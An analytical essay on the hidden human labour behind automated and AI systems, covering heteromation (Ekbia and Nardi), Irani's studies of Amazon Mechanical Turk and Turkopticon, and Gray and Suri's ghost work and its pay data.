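# Heteromation, ghost work and other accounts of the hidden labour behind AI

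## How heteromation draws value from unpaid and low-paid people

Many computer systems that look automatic depend on people. Workers label the photographs used to train image classifiers, moderators read posts that filters cannot classify, and customers write the reviews on review sites. Most of these people earn little, and many earn nothing. Researchers have several names for this hidden work. "Ghost work", the title of a 2019 book by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, refers to paid on-demand jobs behind services that seem automated. "Heteromation", a term from 2014, is much broader and includes activities that most people would not call work.

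The word "heteromation" comes from Hamid Ekbia of Indiana University and Bonnie Nardi of the University of California, Irvine, both then professors of informatics. Nardi had published an anthropological study of World of Warcraft players, and Ekbia had published *Artificial Dreams* (2008), a technical critique of artificial intelligence. *Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) describes artificial intelligence as a field with "a long history of hype and false promises". *Auto* is Greek for "self" and *hetero* for "other". In a heteromated system, somebody else has to do part of the job.

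### From a claim about machines to a claim about money

Automation traditionally aimed to remove people from the work. Its ideal was the lights-out factory, where robots would work around the clock in the dark because no people were there to need light. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014), Ekbia and Nardi described a turn away from this ideal. Newer systems push critical tasks to their end users, who become "indispensable mediators" because the systems cannot serve their purpose without them. The people whom automation excluded are brought back, on terms that upset the usual arrangements for pay and recognition. The article's cases were Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for very small paid tasks; the video game League of Legends; Foldit, a game in which players work out the structures of proteins; and social media.

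A year later the pair sharpened the definition with Selma Šabanović, who studies how people interact with robots. Roboticists already used the term "mixed autonomy" for a machine that does some tasks alone and hands certain others, such as identifying an image, to a person. *On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015) argues that heteromation is different because a heteromated system is never autonomous. Its example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that did not clean the house on its own. Its owners had to move furniture, pick things up off the floor, put up barriers and free it from corners it couldn't navigate.

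Ekbia and Nardi's emphasis had shifted by 2017, when their book *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* defined heteromation as the extraction of economic value from cheap or free labour in computer networks. *From Form to Content* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2018) goes further and calls it a new method of capital accumulation, a new way for the owners of wealth to turn it into more wealth. Its example is Uber, where the driver supplies the car, bears the risk and gets no health insurance or holiday, while the company supplies the algorithm that matches driver to passenger. The driver is hardly an "end user" in the 2014 sense, because the end user of a taxi is the passenger. *Keynes's Grandchildren and Marx's Gig Workers* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2019) places heteromation in the history of capitalism and treats fears that human labour will become irrelevant as a recurring theme that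 draws attention away from hidden ways of creating value.

The 2014 definition concerns how a system functions, while the 2017 definition concerns who profits from it. Often both apply, but not always. The 2015 paper lists NASA's Mars rovers among the machines that depend on unacknowledged human effort, because a science team had to organise itself around the robot to make it useful. The rovers fit the 2014 definition well but the 2017 one badly, since the team consisted of professional scientists on a public mission and no owner was getting their work for almost nothing.

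A lawsuit supplies the opposite case. Berg (2017), in *Heteromation, and other stories of computing and capitalism*, a review that takes its title from the book, recounts a class action of 2015 against Google over reCAPTCHA, the images of text that a website asks visitors to type out to show that they are human. The plaintiff, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, alleged that the first image did the security check and that the second was there only so that users would transcribe material for Google, unpaid and uninformed. If she was right, the login would have worked perfectly well without the second image, and the typing was heteromation by the 2017 definition only. (Unless the system in question is Google's transcription project, in which case the typists are indispensable again. A good deal hangs on where one draws the edge of "the system".)

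The two definitions also require different evidence. An observer can show that people are indispensable by watching what happens when they stop working. Showing that someone profits from them requires tracing where the money goes, which is usually harder.

### How a company comes by the work

Heteromation starts with a gap that software cannot fill. In robotics and some other areas, Ekbia and colleagues see a regular sequence. A company introduces an invention, promising that it will automate some activity and lighten people's load, but the technology falls short. People then do the remaining work as users, customers, participants or cheap labourers, without credit or pay. On social media, the gap exists even without a broken promise. A network like LinkedIn never offered to write its members' profiles, but its database is empty until users fill it.

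People must then be willing to fill the gap, or have no choice. Nardi and Ekbia describe participants as "seduced" into games and social media and "forced" into self-service, or into "gatekeeper apps" such as Academia.edu, which hosts academic papers. Other people fall between the two, taking part because their job seems to require it or because social habit makes it awkward to refuse.

When people are drawn in by seduction, the rewards also make the activity feel like something other than work. Ekbia and colleagues list rewards that are compelling but sparse, and mostly not money: likes, follows and endorsements (which they call "micro-validation"), the mental stimulation of a game, a sense of physical improvement from a fitness tracker, and sometimes plain altruism. Designers can encourage the feeling that the activity isn't work. In citizen science, where members of the public collect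 or sort data for researchers, the book finds that organisers arrange things to "give the impression that participants volunteer and are not working for free", a line that Irani (2021) quotes in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, a review of the book. This account fits games and social media much better than self-checkout or MTurk, because shoppers don't mistake scanning their own groceries for fun, and people who do tasks on MTurk for money know that they are working.

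Finally, the owner keeps most of the activity's value. Social networks sell their users' personal information to other companies or use it to target advertising. Less obviously, owners also save on management, because participants often train, schedule and discipline one another. League of Legends, for example, had a Tribunal in which players did much of the publisher's disciplinary work. They reported and judged other players for bad behaviour, and an algorithm turned their judgments into punishments.

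In the book, Ekbia and Nardi sort the labour that companies obtain in this way into five kinds. Posting on social media is communicative labour. Cognitive labour includes self-service and microwork, which is paid online work split into very small tasks, such as labelling one image. Players who write modifications that extend a game do creative labour. Groups of citizen scientists do organizing labour, which Ekbia and Nardi treat as a matter of collaboration. Emotional labour is the hardest kind to spot because it is often part of a job that already pays a wage.

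The book's best example of how easily such labour goes unnoticed comes from Brazil, where banks placed "self-service" kiosks in shops and offices far from the cities. As Irani retells the case, customers could not serve themselves. Shopkeepers and internet café workers translated customers' requests into operations the machine would accept, made repairs, and advised customers on much else in their lives. They received no share of the value the banks gained, and said they did the work out of civic feeling and for the sake of their relations with neighbours.

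Nardi and Ekbia noticed that their five kinds of labour were similar to five human capabilities that the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, had used to rank occupations by how much of the work machines could take over. McKinsey concluded that people would still be needed to work alongside machines. Nardi and Ekbia replied that people were already doing so, many of them without pay.

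### PARO, the robot seal

The most closely observed case is PARO, a toy-like robot shaped like a baby seal. Sensors and microphones under its white plush fur detect touch, sound and hugging. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, meant it for people with dementia, and several studies found that it improved their mood, lowered their stress and brought them into contact with others. Shibata wrote in 2012 that PARO "acts autonomously", responding to its surroundings as a living thing would, but in a 2007 talk he had said that it had few functions of its own and that interaction with people expanded them.

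Most research on the robot measured health outcomes after people had spent time with it, which fits the first of these descriptions. Chang, Šabanović and Huber (2014), in *Observational study of naturalistic interactions with the socially assistive robot PARO*, instead put the seal in a public area of a US nursing home for three months and recorded what residents, staff and visitors did. Residents rarely approached it on their own. Many did not notice it or hesitated, particularly the first time, and others divided their attention between the seal and the television, a puzzle or the people around them. Staff or relatives started and sustained most of the successful encounters. Where staff placed the robot also mattered, because other things in view drew people's attention away from it.

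There is still evidence that PARO works. *Situated Analysis of Interactions between Cognitively Impaired Older Adults and the Therapeutic Robot PARO* (Chang, Šabanović and Huber, 2013) confirmed that participants touched and talked more during an earlier eight-week study of group sessions. But a therapist ran those sessions, asking questions, demonstrating what to do with the seal, pointing out what others in the group were doing, and changing methods from one person to the next. The robot's promoters also seem to have concluded that this human work matters. A long-term collaborator of Shibata's began writing guidelines for introducing PARO to older people, and Shibata helped to develop training and certification for caregivers.

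Ekbia and colleagues call PARO, a robotic seal, "canonically heteromated". Its therapeutic effect depends on nurses, relatives and therapists, whose work is left out when the robot is called "autonomous". They add that its resemblance to a baby animal helps conceal this effort, because tending it feels like affection rather than operating a machine. Šabanović is an author of both the observational studies and the paper that applies the concept, so the interpretation is not independent of the original research.

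The PARO case is strong evidence for the 2014 definition, though it is slightly less special than it sounds, since a piano in the day room would also stay silent until somebody played it. The difference is that people describe PARO as autonomous, which they don't do with a piano.

The case for the 2017 definition is much weaker. Ekbia and colleagues say that the owners of nursing homes extract profit from patients' labour, and that selling PARO is "presumably an economic incentive" for its inventor, but neither remark is a measurement. Nurses are already paid to look after residents, and according to Irani's account of the book, caregivers also used PARO as a respite from the strain of interacting with residents, so some of the benefit went to them. It would help to know whether the time spent on PARO came on top of a full shift, or whether homes hired fewer people because they had the robot.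 Shibata did promote social robots as a way to save costs, which suggests reduced hiring but doesn't establish it.

### One word for gaming and for poverty wages

Low pay alone does not make a job heteromated. Ekbia and Nardi exclude work in fast food, construction, coffee bars, Walmart and nursing homes, although they think such jobs go along with heteromation as a source of cheap, mobile labour. Nursing homes look odd on that list, because caregivers who use PARO, the robotic seal, do heteromated work. The most likely explanation is that a caregiver's job is ordinary low-paid work and only the time spent making the seal effective is heteromated. On that reading, the concept applies to particular activities rather than whole jobs, which explains how it can cover so much of what people do in their free time.

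Heteromation covers self-service checkouts, online reviews, gaming, citizen science and MTurk. This breadth helps show that a supermarket whose customers scan their own shopping and a website whose customers write its reviews benefit in the same way, by obtaining useful work at little or no cost and without an employer's obligations. It also allowed the concept to include the Brazilian kiosks, which most scholars of digital labour had overlooked and which involve neither surveillance nor gig work. More recently, *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) applied the term to the annotators, content moderators and fact-checkers behind AI systems.

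The term "heteromation" can mislead because it covers both pastimes and livelihoods. Someone who spends the evening in an online game has chosen to play and can stop without losing anything. Someone doing tasks on MTurk for about two dollars an hour, the figure Nardi and Ekbia give, may need the money for basic living expenses. Calling both of them heteromated labourers can make the gamer's situation sound more serious than it is, or the worker's less serious.

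This is partly a dispute about what the word "labour" is for. *What Should a Good Concept of Labour Do?* (Rudolf-Cibien and Pencolé, 2024) treats digital labour as a problem of conceptual engineering, in which one first settles the purpose of a concept and then decides what it covers. The gamer and the MTurk worker may well belong together if the purpose is to explain where a company's revenue comes from, but they plainly do not if it is to decide who needs a minimum wage. The line is not always where one would expect, however. Berg also mentions a suit by Yelp reviewers who said they were owed the minimum wage for the time they spent writing.

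Ekbia and Nardi answer this in several texts, most fully in *The Political Economy of Computing* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2015). *The Political Economy of Computing* argues that admirers of online participation focus too narrowly on its short-term emotional rewards. Over a longer period, people get less and less in return for their labour, and contributors who give their work away lower the earnings of those who used to sell it, such as writers and other creative professionals. Nardi and Ekbia add that much of this activity replaces tasks that paid workers once did, and that it is the entire basis of businesses like Yelp and Tripadvisor. On this view, whether people enjoy writing a review does not affect whether it is labour.

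That is a good answer to anyone who denies that reviews or self-checkout involve work, but it is only partly convincing for gaming. It covers players who write documentation, train newcomers or settle disputes, since a publisher might otherwise have to hire someone for that. It is much less clear what paid job disappears when a person simply plays. The definition also doesn't rank activities by how badly they affect people. Two activities can enrich a company in the same way even if one leaves a person unable to pay the rent and the other does no harm. Nardi and Ekbia acknowledge this range, describing their own questions as running from "life and death matters" of earning enough to survive down to "petty corporate diktats" about how a website sorts its reviews.

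### What Ekbia and Nardi would do about it

Ekbia and colleagues propose different remedies for different cases. For care robots, they rejected two existing proposals. The psychologist Sherry Turkle had suggested restricting robots to jobs that people cannot or will not do, such as lifting immobile patients. They thought this was nostalgic for a time when families had the leisure to look after their own. The technologist Jaron Lanier had suggested paying users tiny sums for each contribution. They objected that adopting micropayments means accepting the rules that corporations have set, and that the payments "amount to very little". They preferred raising caregivers' wages to reflect the skill of using a robot well, and pointed to French law, under which members of a household can receive compensation for domestic and care work.

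The 2015 essay on political economy suggests that software designers ask of any new system what economic value it generates, who benefits most and who loses out, and whether the division of labour it creates makes people's lives better. In *Social Inequality and HCI* (2016), Ekbia and Nardi propose that researchers in human-computer interaction study technologies that might spread wealth more evenly, and they give employee-owned companies and public benefit corporations as examples.

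The book's more ambitious chapter "Utopias", as Irani summarises it, calls for taking food, housing and care out of the market so that everyone can count on them. Its specific reforms include a universal basic income, a regular payment to every person whether or not they have a job. A basic income suits a concept as broad as heteromation, because nobody has to decide whether an evening of gaming was labour before paying it. It would not change the price a client sets for a task on MTurk, but it would give workers another source of money, so they could afford to turn the task down.

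## How Mechanical Turk hides its workers: Lilly Irani's account

Amazon launched the Mechanical Turk (MTurk) marketplace in November 2005 and, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), closed it permanently on September 30, 2026. Much of what scholars say about hidden online labour goes back to studies of MTurk by Lilly Irani, a former Google designer who became a professor of communication at the University of California, San Diego. Clients on MTurk had a great deal of control over workers but saw almost nothing of them. Workers had trouble turning down bad tasks because it was hard to find out which ones were bad.

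MTurk began as a way to fix Amazon's own catalogue. Different sellers often uploaded the same product, and Amazon's engineers could not write software that reliably found the duplicates, so they built a website where employees could look for them in spare moments. They later opened it to outside workers and clients. Amazon was unusually candid in naming it after the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing "automaton" with a chess master hidden inside.

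### One batch of tasks

Suppose that an online shop wants to know the colour of each of 1,000 jackets. With a valid credit card, the shop could register as a requester, Amazon's word for a client. It could then post the batch through a web form, or write a program that sent the tasks to workers through MTurk's API, a set of commands that other programs can use. The shop would set a price for each photograph, say three cents. Without interviewing anybody, it could limit the batch to workers in certain countries, workers who had passed certain tests, or workers with a high approval rating (the percentage of their past tasks that requesters had accepted).

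Workers saw a list of available batches, each with a short description, a price and a display name chosen by the requester. LinkedIn, for example, used the name "Oscar Smith" for its business card transcription tasks. Workers could look at a sample, accept a task, and do one photograph or several hundred.

Requesters received the answers in a spreadsheet or directly in their own programs. Each answer came with the time the worker had taken and a random-looking string of letters and numbers that identified the worker. Irani (2015) points out in *The cultural work of microwork* that requesters who wanted only data never had to deal with a particular person.

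The requester then approved or rejected each answer. For approved work, the requester paid the worker and also paid Amazon a fee. Workers earned nothing for rejected work, although the requester could keep and use it. The rejection form asked for a reason. Silberman and Irani note in *Operating an employer reputation system* that it accepted anything except a blank, so some requesters typed "X" or "1". Workers could complain to the requester, who did not have to reply. Amazon's terms ruled out any role for the company in disputes.

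The shop still has to decide which answers are right, preferably without checking all 1,000 jackets itself. One common method was a majority vote. The program gives each photograph to two workers and pays both if their answers agree. If they disagree, it sends the photograph to a third worker, pays the two whose answers match and rejects the other answer.

This works well for a bright red jacket. But suppose the jacket is teal, the form offers only "blue" and "green", and 60 percent of people would choose blue. The first two workers will disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and each time somebody will go unpaid for a defensible answer. Green will win the vote about 35 percent of the time, so the unpaid worker will sometimes be the one who gave the more popular answer. The shop's database will list the jacket as blue or green, with no sign that anyone disagreed.

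The mark a rejection leaves on the worker's record matters more than the three cents lost. A newcomer with 100 approved tasks who then gets ten rejections drops to an approval rating of about 91 percent and may no longer qualify for better-paid batches. The same ten rejections would barely change the rating of someone with 100,000 approved tasks.

Requesters needed some defence against people who clicked at random for money, and Silberman and Irani concede that rejecting work did this fairly well. Many requesters also planted questions whose answers they already knew. Some of their other filters were cruder. At one meetup, Irani heard engineers joke that they would block anyone who answered a cricket question correctly, because that person was probably in India.

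Requesters had little reason to look into individual cases. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned work on a large scale, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker's pay. The head of another company treated complaints as data. If a task drew many of them, his team would consider revising the algorithm that judged the answers, but Irani and Silberman report in *Turkopticon* that the team rarely changed the original decisions.

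### "Innovative" and "menial" work

Most critics of MTurk wrote about pay. Irani argues that not seeing the workers, besides being convenient, protected requesters' idea of themselves. Someone who hires 60,000 temporary workers is running an enormous data-processing operation and has to think about wages and grievances. MTurk made this look like writing a few lines of code and getting back 60,000 answers, which let requesters feel like inventors. This is what Irani means by MTurk's "cultural work".

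Requesters used MTurk to hand off the tedious parts of their projects, which left their own jobs more creative. They saw workers only through answers to simple questions, so they could easily assume that workers couldn't handle anything harder. In Irani's view, MTurk helped to produce the difference between "innovative" and "menial" workers rather than merely sorting people who already differed. The workers' qualifications give her some support. Silberman and Irani cite figures compiled by an MTurk worker, in which nearly 58 percent of the most active workers had at least a bachelor's degree.

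Irani gives the example of Stig Hammond, a blogger who wrote about MTurk's launch in 2005. When an automatic email system at Hammond's office broke down, a well-regarded colleague called Wamique was assigned to sort the messages by hand. Hammond felt bad about giving him "mindless work", and the office nicknamed him "the Human API". Hammond saw MTurk as a solution because the same work could go to strangers outside the building, so nobody had to treat a colleague like a machine.

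Crowdsourcing companies also had a financial reason not to look like employers. Irani describes an industry panel where the head of one such company wondered aloud whether it was a labour business or a software business. An investor replied that software companies got higher valuations, and had invested in the hope that this was one. Irani had seen something similar at Google. In *Difference Work* (Irani and Sengul-Jones), a published conversation, she recalls designing a page that told advertisers Google was checking their links, without revealing that people in India did the checking.

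Irani's evidence comes from four years as a participant and observer. She attended three crowdsourcing conferences, interviewed executives, read online discussions and analysed MTurk's design. This is good evidence about the design, since anyone with a requester's account could have confirmed what requesters saw. It also shows that some influential people talked about workers as she says they did, but not how common this was. People who go to crowdsourcing conferences are probably keener on innovation than the average client, and programmers may have thought of themselves as innovators long before they used MTurk. A comparison with clients on a site that displayed workers' names and faces would help to separate the effect of the interface from the attitudes people brought to it. Her argument also fits some requesters better than others. Social scientists who ran surveys on MTurk needed human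 respondents, so they were unlikely to think of workers as software.

Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice president in charge of MTurk, told Irani that showing so little about workers made hiring efficient and prevented discrimination by race or gender. That is a reasonable argument for hiding names and photographs, but it doesn't explain why workers couldn't see how often a requester rejected work, a figure that Amazon had and could have displayed.

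Hiding the workers eventually caused trouble for requesters too. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites 2023 research in which up to 46 percent of MTurk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Requesters who received only an ID, a time and an answer would have had difficulty noticing this.

### Turkopticon

In 2008 Irani posted a task on MTurk asking workers to write a "Bill of Rights" for themselves. Of the 67 people who replied, 35 felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Only seven explicitly mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. Requesters could screen workers by approval rating, but workers had no comparable record of requesters, so Irani and the programmer Six Silberman built one.

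They launched Turkopticon in January 2009 as a website and a browser extension. Workers rated requesters out of five for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, and added a written comment. The extension put a small button beside each requester's name in MTurk's task list, and pointing at it showed the requester's average ratings. To protect reviewers from retaliation, the site obscured their email addresses. The name plays on the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching, though Turkopticon had workers watch the requesters.

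By January 2016 users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. Silberman and Irani also describe a 2014 experiment in which economists found that requesters with good ratings paid effective wages about 40 percent higher than those with neutral or bad ratings, and attracted workers at nearly twice the rate. The ratings therefore reflected real differences in pay and influenced which requesters workers chose.

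The makers openly acknowledged problems with the reviews. Two dollars an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States, but both used the same five-point scale. Some requesters reviewed themselves. Some workers threatened bad reviews unless a requester paid for work that both sides knew was poor. One user published a graduate student's account details and urged others to report him as a scammer. The student then received threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company later called CrowdFlower, had paid workers to write 300 of the first reviews to get the site started, and eventually received more low ratings than any other requester.

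A more basic problem was that Turkopticon made MTurk easier to tolerate. Its makers had hoped to shame Amazon into building its own rating system. In a Q&A on the website of IG Metall, the German trade union Silberman later joined, they reported that Amazon's executives instead said "the community handles the problems". Irani and Silberman had already acknowledged in 2013 that their tool helped legitimise MTurk by protecting its workers.

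Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, describe the problems that publicity caused. Journalists called Turkopticon "Union 2.0" and presented its designers as rescuers of helpless workers. In fact, the workers ran busy forums and wrote their own software. Reports that workers earned one or two dollars an hour even attracted new requesters who hoped to pay that little. The coverage repeated the division between clever inventors and menial workers that Irani had criticised, and now cast her as one of the inventors. She and Silberman began refusing to help with articles unless the journalist also spoke to workers.

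They eventually handed the project over to a committee of MTurk workers, which took charge in 2019. Irani (2025) writes in *Turkopticon* that ten years of shared reviews had not led to an organised struggle, and that volunteers were burning out while Amazon relied on their unpaid work. The committee campaigned against mass rejections, in which a requester refuses to pay for an entire batch of work, and proposed a limit on how many of those rejections could count against a worker's rating.

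In 2022, AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of an error in its own code. Workers lost about $700 in total, and each rejection also counted against a worker's record. Amazon admitted the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate the workers. The campaign had not won its demands by 2024, when Turkopticon widened its work to data workers on all platforms. An organiser says in TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* that some people were still working on MTurk nearly full time when Amazon announced the closure. Requesters could still reject work for 30 days after the closing date.

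### Does MTurk do "more than heteromate"?

Irani's 2021 review of *Heteromation* is largely favourable. Scholars had been studying related activities separately and giving each its own name, such as "ghost work", "playbor" for gaming and Facebook use, or "prosumer" for consumers who also produce. Irani credits Ekbia and Nardi with connecting these activities by asking how companies get people to take part in each one and how much of the resulting value those people receive. This let the book cover much more than ghost work.

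She is less happy with "Utopias", the chapter on alternatives. It argues mainly with economists and business writers, and dismisses Indigenous movements as "disconnected" and "doomed". Irani points to the protests at Standing Rock, where campaigners against an oil pipeline combined media work, environmental reports and alliances with other movements, and to the Tribal Digital Village, an example of Indigenous communities building technology for themselves. This is a fair criticism of a chapter on how to live differently, but it doesn't affect the book's account of how companies extract value.

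Her other objection is that the book neglects feminist and race scholarship. Ekbia and Nardi show that companies treat certain human abilities as free for the taking, but Irani wants to know whose abilities, and why theirs. She cites work by Lisa Nakamura on Black women who report their own harassment on Twitter and so moderate the site for nothing. They are hardly doing it for emotional satisfaction, the motive that the book emphasises. (Ekbia and Nardi do say that some people are forced into heteromated labour, so the example may be a gap in their coverage more than a contradiction.)

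Irani writes that MTurk "does more than heteromate" because it renews an old hierarchy. In the early 20th century, a "computer" was a person, usually a woman, who did skilled calculations for scientists and engineers. Women later translated scientists' formulas into operations for the first electronic machines. The scientists became famous, but historians mostly left the women out. Irani argues that MTurk again divided people into those who have ideas and those who compute.

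The concept of heteromation could explain part of this. Low status helps to explain low pay, since a requester who thinks a task is mindless will find three cents reasonable pay. Hiding workers also raised the value of crowdsourcing companies, which is a way for owners to profit from cheap labour. Ekbia and Nardi were already concerned with recognition as well as pay in their 2014 article.

The rest of the hierarchy doesn't fit so easily. If requesters had paid $40 an hour, the labour would not have been cheap, so MTurk would not have been heteromated by the 2017 definition. Yet workers could still have appeared as strings of letters and numbers, and programmers could still have taken the credit. The women "computers" had low standing before there were computer networks through which to extract value, while supermarket customers scan their groceries for free without losing status. Ekbia and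 Nardi could add status to their theory as one reason why labour is cheap, but they would need another theory to explain why low-status work falls to particular groups.

Irani's parallel with the 1940s is convincing about how MTurk divided work and credit. It cannot show whether MTurk also renewed a hierarchy of gender or race, because that depends on who the workers and requesters were.

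## Why automation keeps creating tasks for people: Gray and Suri's ghost work

MTurk began with a job that Amazon's software could not do. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) argue that such work keeps coming back in new forms because each time software improves, companies give it something harder to do.

The meaning of "ghost work" shifts in Gray and Suri's writing. They first use the term for the "opaque world of employment" behind apps, websites and AI systems, where people do paid tasks that companies often hide on purpose. A page later they call on-demand employment "neither inherently good nor bad", and say that it can become ghost work when it has no clear definition and the consumers who benefit can't see it. Their *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* describes ghost work as labour conditions that "fail to see or intentionally devalue" people's contributions. Gray gave the clearest definition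 at a roundtable reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We'll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*, where she said the term meant "not the work itself, but the work conditions".

On this definition, captioning a video for money is not ghost work in itself. It becomes ghost work if the captioner has no settled legal status and viewers assume software wrote the captions. The book doesn't always stick to this definition. It describes all four platforms in the study as "ghost work platforms", including two that it presents as examples of how to treat workers properly. Matt Bodie, who reviewed the book for the legal journal Jotwell, also noticed that it sometimes applies the term to all sorts of platform workers. The stricter sense is more useful, because under it a job can stop being ghost work while the tasks stay the same.

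### The last mile

Gray and Suri's main illustration is an Uber ride in Chicago. In 2016 Uber introduced Real-Time ID Check, which compares a driver's selfie with the photograph on file. A driver, whom they call Sam, has shaved off his beard. The software finds that the pictures don't match and suspends his account. It then sends both pictures through an API to CrowdFlower, where Ayesha, a woman in Hyderabad, accepts the task. She will earn nothing if she doesn't answer before a timer runs out. She decides that the eyes and dimples are the same and clicks "okay". Sam picks up his passenger, and neither of them learns that Ayesha was involved.

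Gray and Suri write that such checks decide one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or about 13,000 a day. They "never saw" Ayesha's work for CrowdFlower, and imagined the scene after spending time with her and people like her. The scene is therefore more an explanation of how the process works than evidence.

This is a good explanation because Ayesha's task is new. Before Uber had an automatic check, there were no failed matches for anyone to look at.

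Gray and Suri call the gap between what a computer can do and what a person can do "the last mile". A company launches a service that software can mostly run, and the software sends the cases it can't handle to people. Their answers settle those cases and often become training examples for the software, which gradually needs less help with that task. Meanwhile, engineers have started on something harder, or the technology has created a new need. Social networks, for instance, grew until companies had far more posts to check than their filters could manage. So people get new tasks, and the process starts again. Gray and Suri call this the "paradox of automation's last mile", in which the desire to eliminate human labour keeps generating tasks for humans.

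Gray and Suri think the pattern is much older than computers. In the late 1800s, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make by hand the decorative shirt pieces that were too delicate for the machines.

Gray and Suri make both a strong and a cautious version of the claim. They write in one sentence that the desire to eliminate labour "always" generates new tasks, and in another that "we can't be sure" anyone will ever complete the last mile. Their examples support the cautious version, since no collection of cases could establish "always". The paradox is also about the creation of new tasks, not the amount of work. If software took over 10,000 hours of image labelling and created 100 hours of checking, the paradox would hold, but nearly all of the labellers would still need other work.

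Some of the book's examples are now out of date. Gray and Suri wrote that filters could not always tell a thumb from a penis, let alone recognise sarcasm, which was fair in the 2010s. By the time MTurk closed, AI systems had taken over some of the simple data tasks it once gave to people, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). This doesn't refute the paradox, which predicts that old tasks will disappear, but it leaves open whether large models have created enough new ones.

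### Who did the work, and why

Gray and Suri both worked for Microsoft. Their five-year study took place in the United States and India, the countries with the largest pools of on-demand workers. The team conducted more than 200 interviews, collected tens of thousands of survey responses, and ran dozens of behavioural experiments and analyses of workers' social networks. The study covered four platforms: MTurk; the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), Microsoft's internal equivalent; LeadGenius, a startup that helps other companies with sales; and Amara, a nonprofit site for captioning and translating video.

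The workers were mostly young and well educated. About 70 percent of those on MTurk and LeadGenius had at least a bachelor's degree, as did more than 85 percent on UHRS. Men made up over 70 percent of UHRS workers but about half of those at LeadGenius.

Across 1,729 surveys, 46 to 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform, said money was their main reason for doing the work. The rest chose self-improvement, such as learning a skill, or self-determination, such as being their own boss. Workers outside the United States were less likely to put money first. Gray and Suri suggest that an Indian worker with a computer, an internet connection and good English probably already had some financial security.

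The interviews show that these motives could be mixed. Asra, who had studied engineering in Australia, stayed at home in Hyderabad with her children and tagged images on MTurk. She said she did it for "money", then explained that earning it let her buy presents for her family and feel "part of something". Lalitha, also in Hyderabad, turned down a promotion at LeadGenius because it meant night and weekend shifts. Carmela, a choreographer in Chicago, could earn more per hour promoting products at events, but preferred captioning for Amara because she could do it while travelling.

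Gray and Suri divide workers into "experimentalists", who try a platform and usually leave; "regulars", who fit in a few hours when they can; and "always-on" workers, who treat it as a full-time job. Roughly 20 percent of the workers did 80 percent of the work, and at Amara 10 to 20 percent did 80 to 90 percent of it. Demand from clients was even more concentrated, with a tenth of MTurk's requesters posting 98 to 99 percent of its tasks.

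The figures on motives are easy to misread because a survey counts an experimentalist and an always-on worker equally, even though the always-on worker does far more tasks. Suppose that half of 100 workers are there mainly for money, including all 20 always-on workers, who do four-fifths of the tasks. If the other 80 workers share the rest evenly, people working mainly for money do 87.5 percent of the tasks, although they are only half of the workers.

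People who disliked the work were also harder to survey, because they left. Justin, a father of two who labelled pictures of sofas, gave up MTurk within a month and called it exploitative. The study is good evidence that workers did the work for a wide range of reasons, and that some patterns recurred on platforms with very different owners. It can't show how common each reason was among all ghost workers, or how many there were. Gray and Suri cite a Pew survey's figure of about 20 million Americans, but that figure included people who did their tasks offline. Another estimate they cite, of 1.25 to 2.5 million, came mainly from a study of Uber drivers.

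### About two dollars an hour

Joan, who lived in Houston with her 81-year-old mother, made some of her best money on MTurk by judging pictures that social media users had reported as offensive. After years of practice, she could earn about $40 in a ten-hour day, or $4 an hour. Nardi and Ekbia put the usual rate at about $2 an hour.

The best measurements of pay support Gray and Suri. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used logs from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension that showed their hourly pay. The logs cover 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

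Working time on MTurk is hard to measure, which makes hourly pay hard to calculate. Hara and colleagues got a median of $1.77 an hour by adding up the time between accepting each task and submitting it or giving it up. Workers often accepted several tasks at once so that others couldn't take them, so this method could count the same minute several times. It also left out the time between tasks. Counting overlapping minutes only once raised the median to $2.11, and including gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowered it to $1.99.

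Unpaid time made a big difference to hourly pay. A worker might spend an hour on tasks that promise $4 in total, but receive only $3.60 because requesters reject a tenth of the work. If she also spent 20 minutes looking for tasks and ten minutes on tasks she gave up because the instructions made no sense, she worked for an hour and a half and earned $2.40 an hour.

Hara and colleagues found that workers lost the most time, 45,778 hours, on tasks they accepted and then gave up. Workers lost about 4,600 hours between tasks and only 240 on rejected work, though the logs showed whether requesters had approved or rejected the work for just 30 percent of tasks. Requesters rejected 0.6 percent of those.

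The figure for abandoned tasks is probably too high. Half of them took less than 29 seconds, but the average was more than six minutes, so some very long entries account for most of the total. Workers may have left those tasks open while they did others. At 28 seconds each, abandoned tasks would have taken about 3,500 hours, less than the gaps. The figure for gaps leaves out any longer than a minute, so it almost certainly understates the time workers spent searching, which may well have been the bigger problem.

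Rejections also harm workers more than the 240-hour figure indicates, because some people probably gave up doubtful tasks to protect their approval rating. A 0.6 percent rejection rate is consistent with another of Gray and Suri's findings, from a national survey with Pew, that 30 percent of gig workers had gone unpaid at least once. If 0.6 percent of tasks were rejected, somebody who submitted 60 would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one rejection.

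The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but this average gives someone who posted a single task the same weight as the requester who posted 405,709. Many of the biggest batches paid badly. Copying text from images, for example, paid a median of $1.13 an hour.

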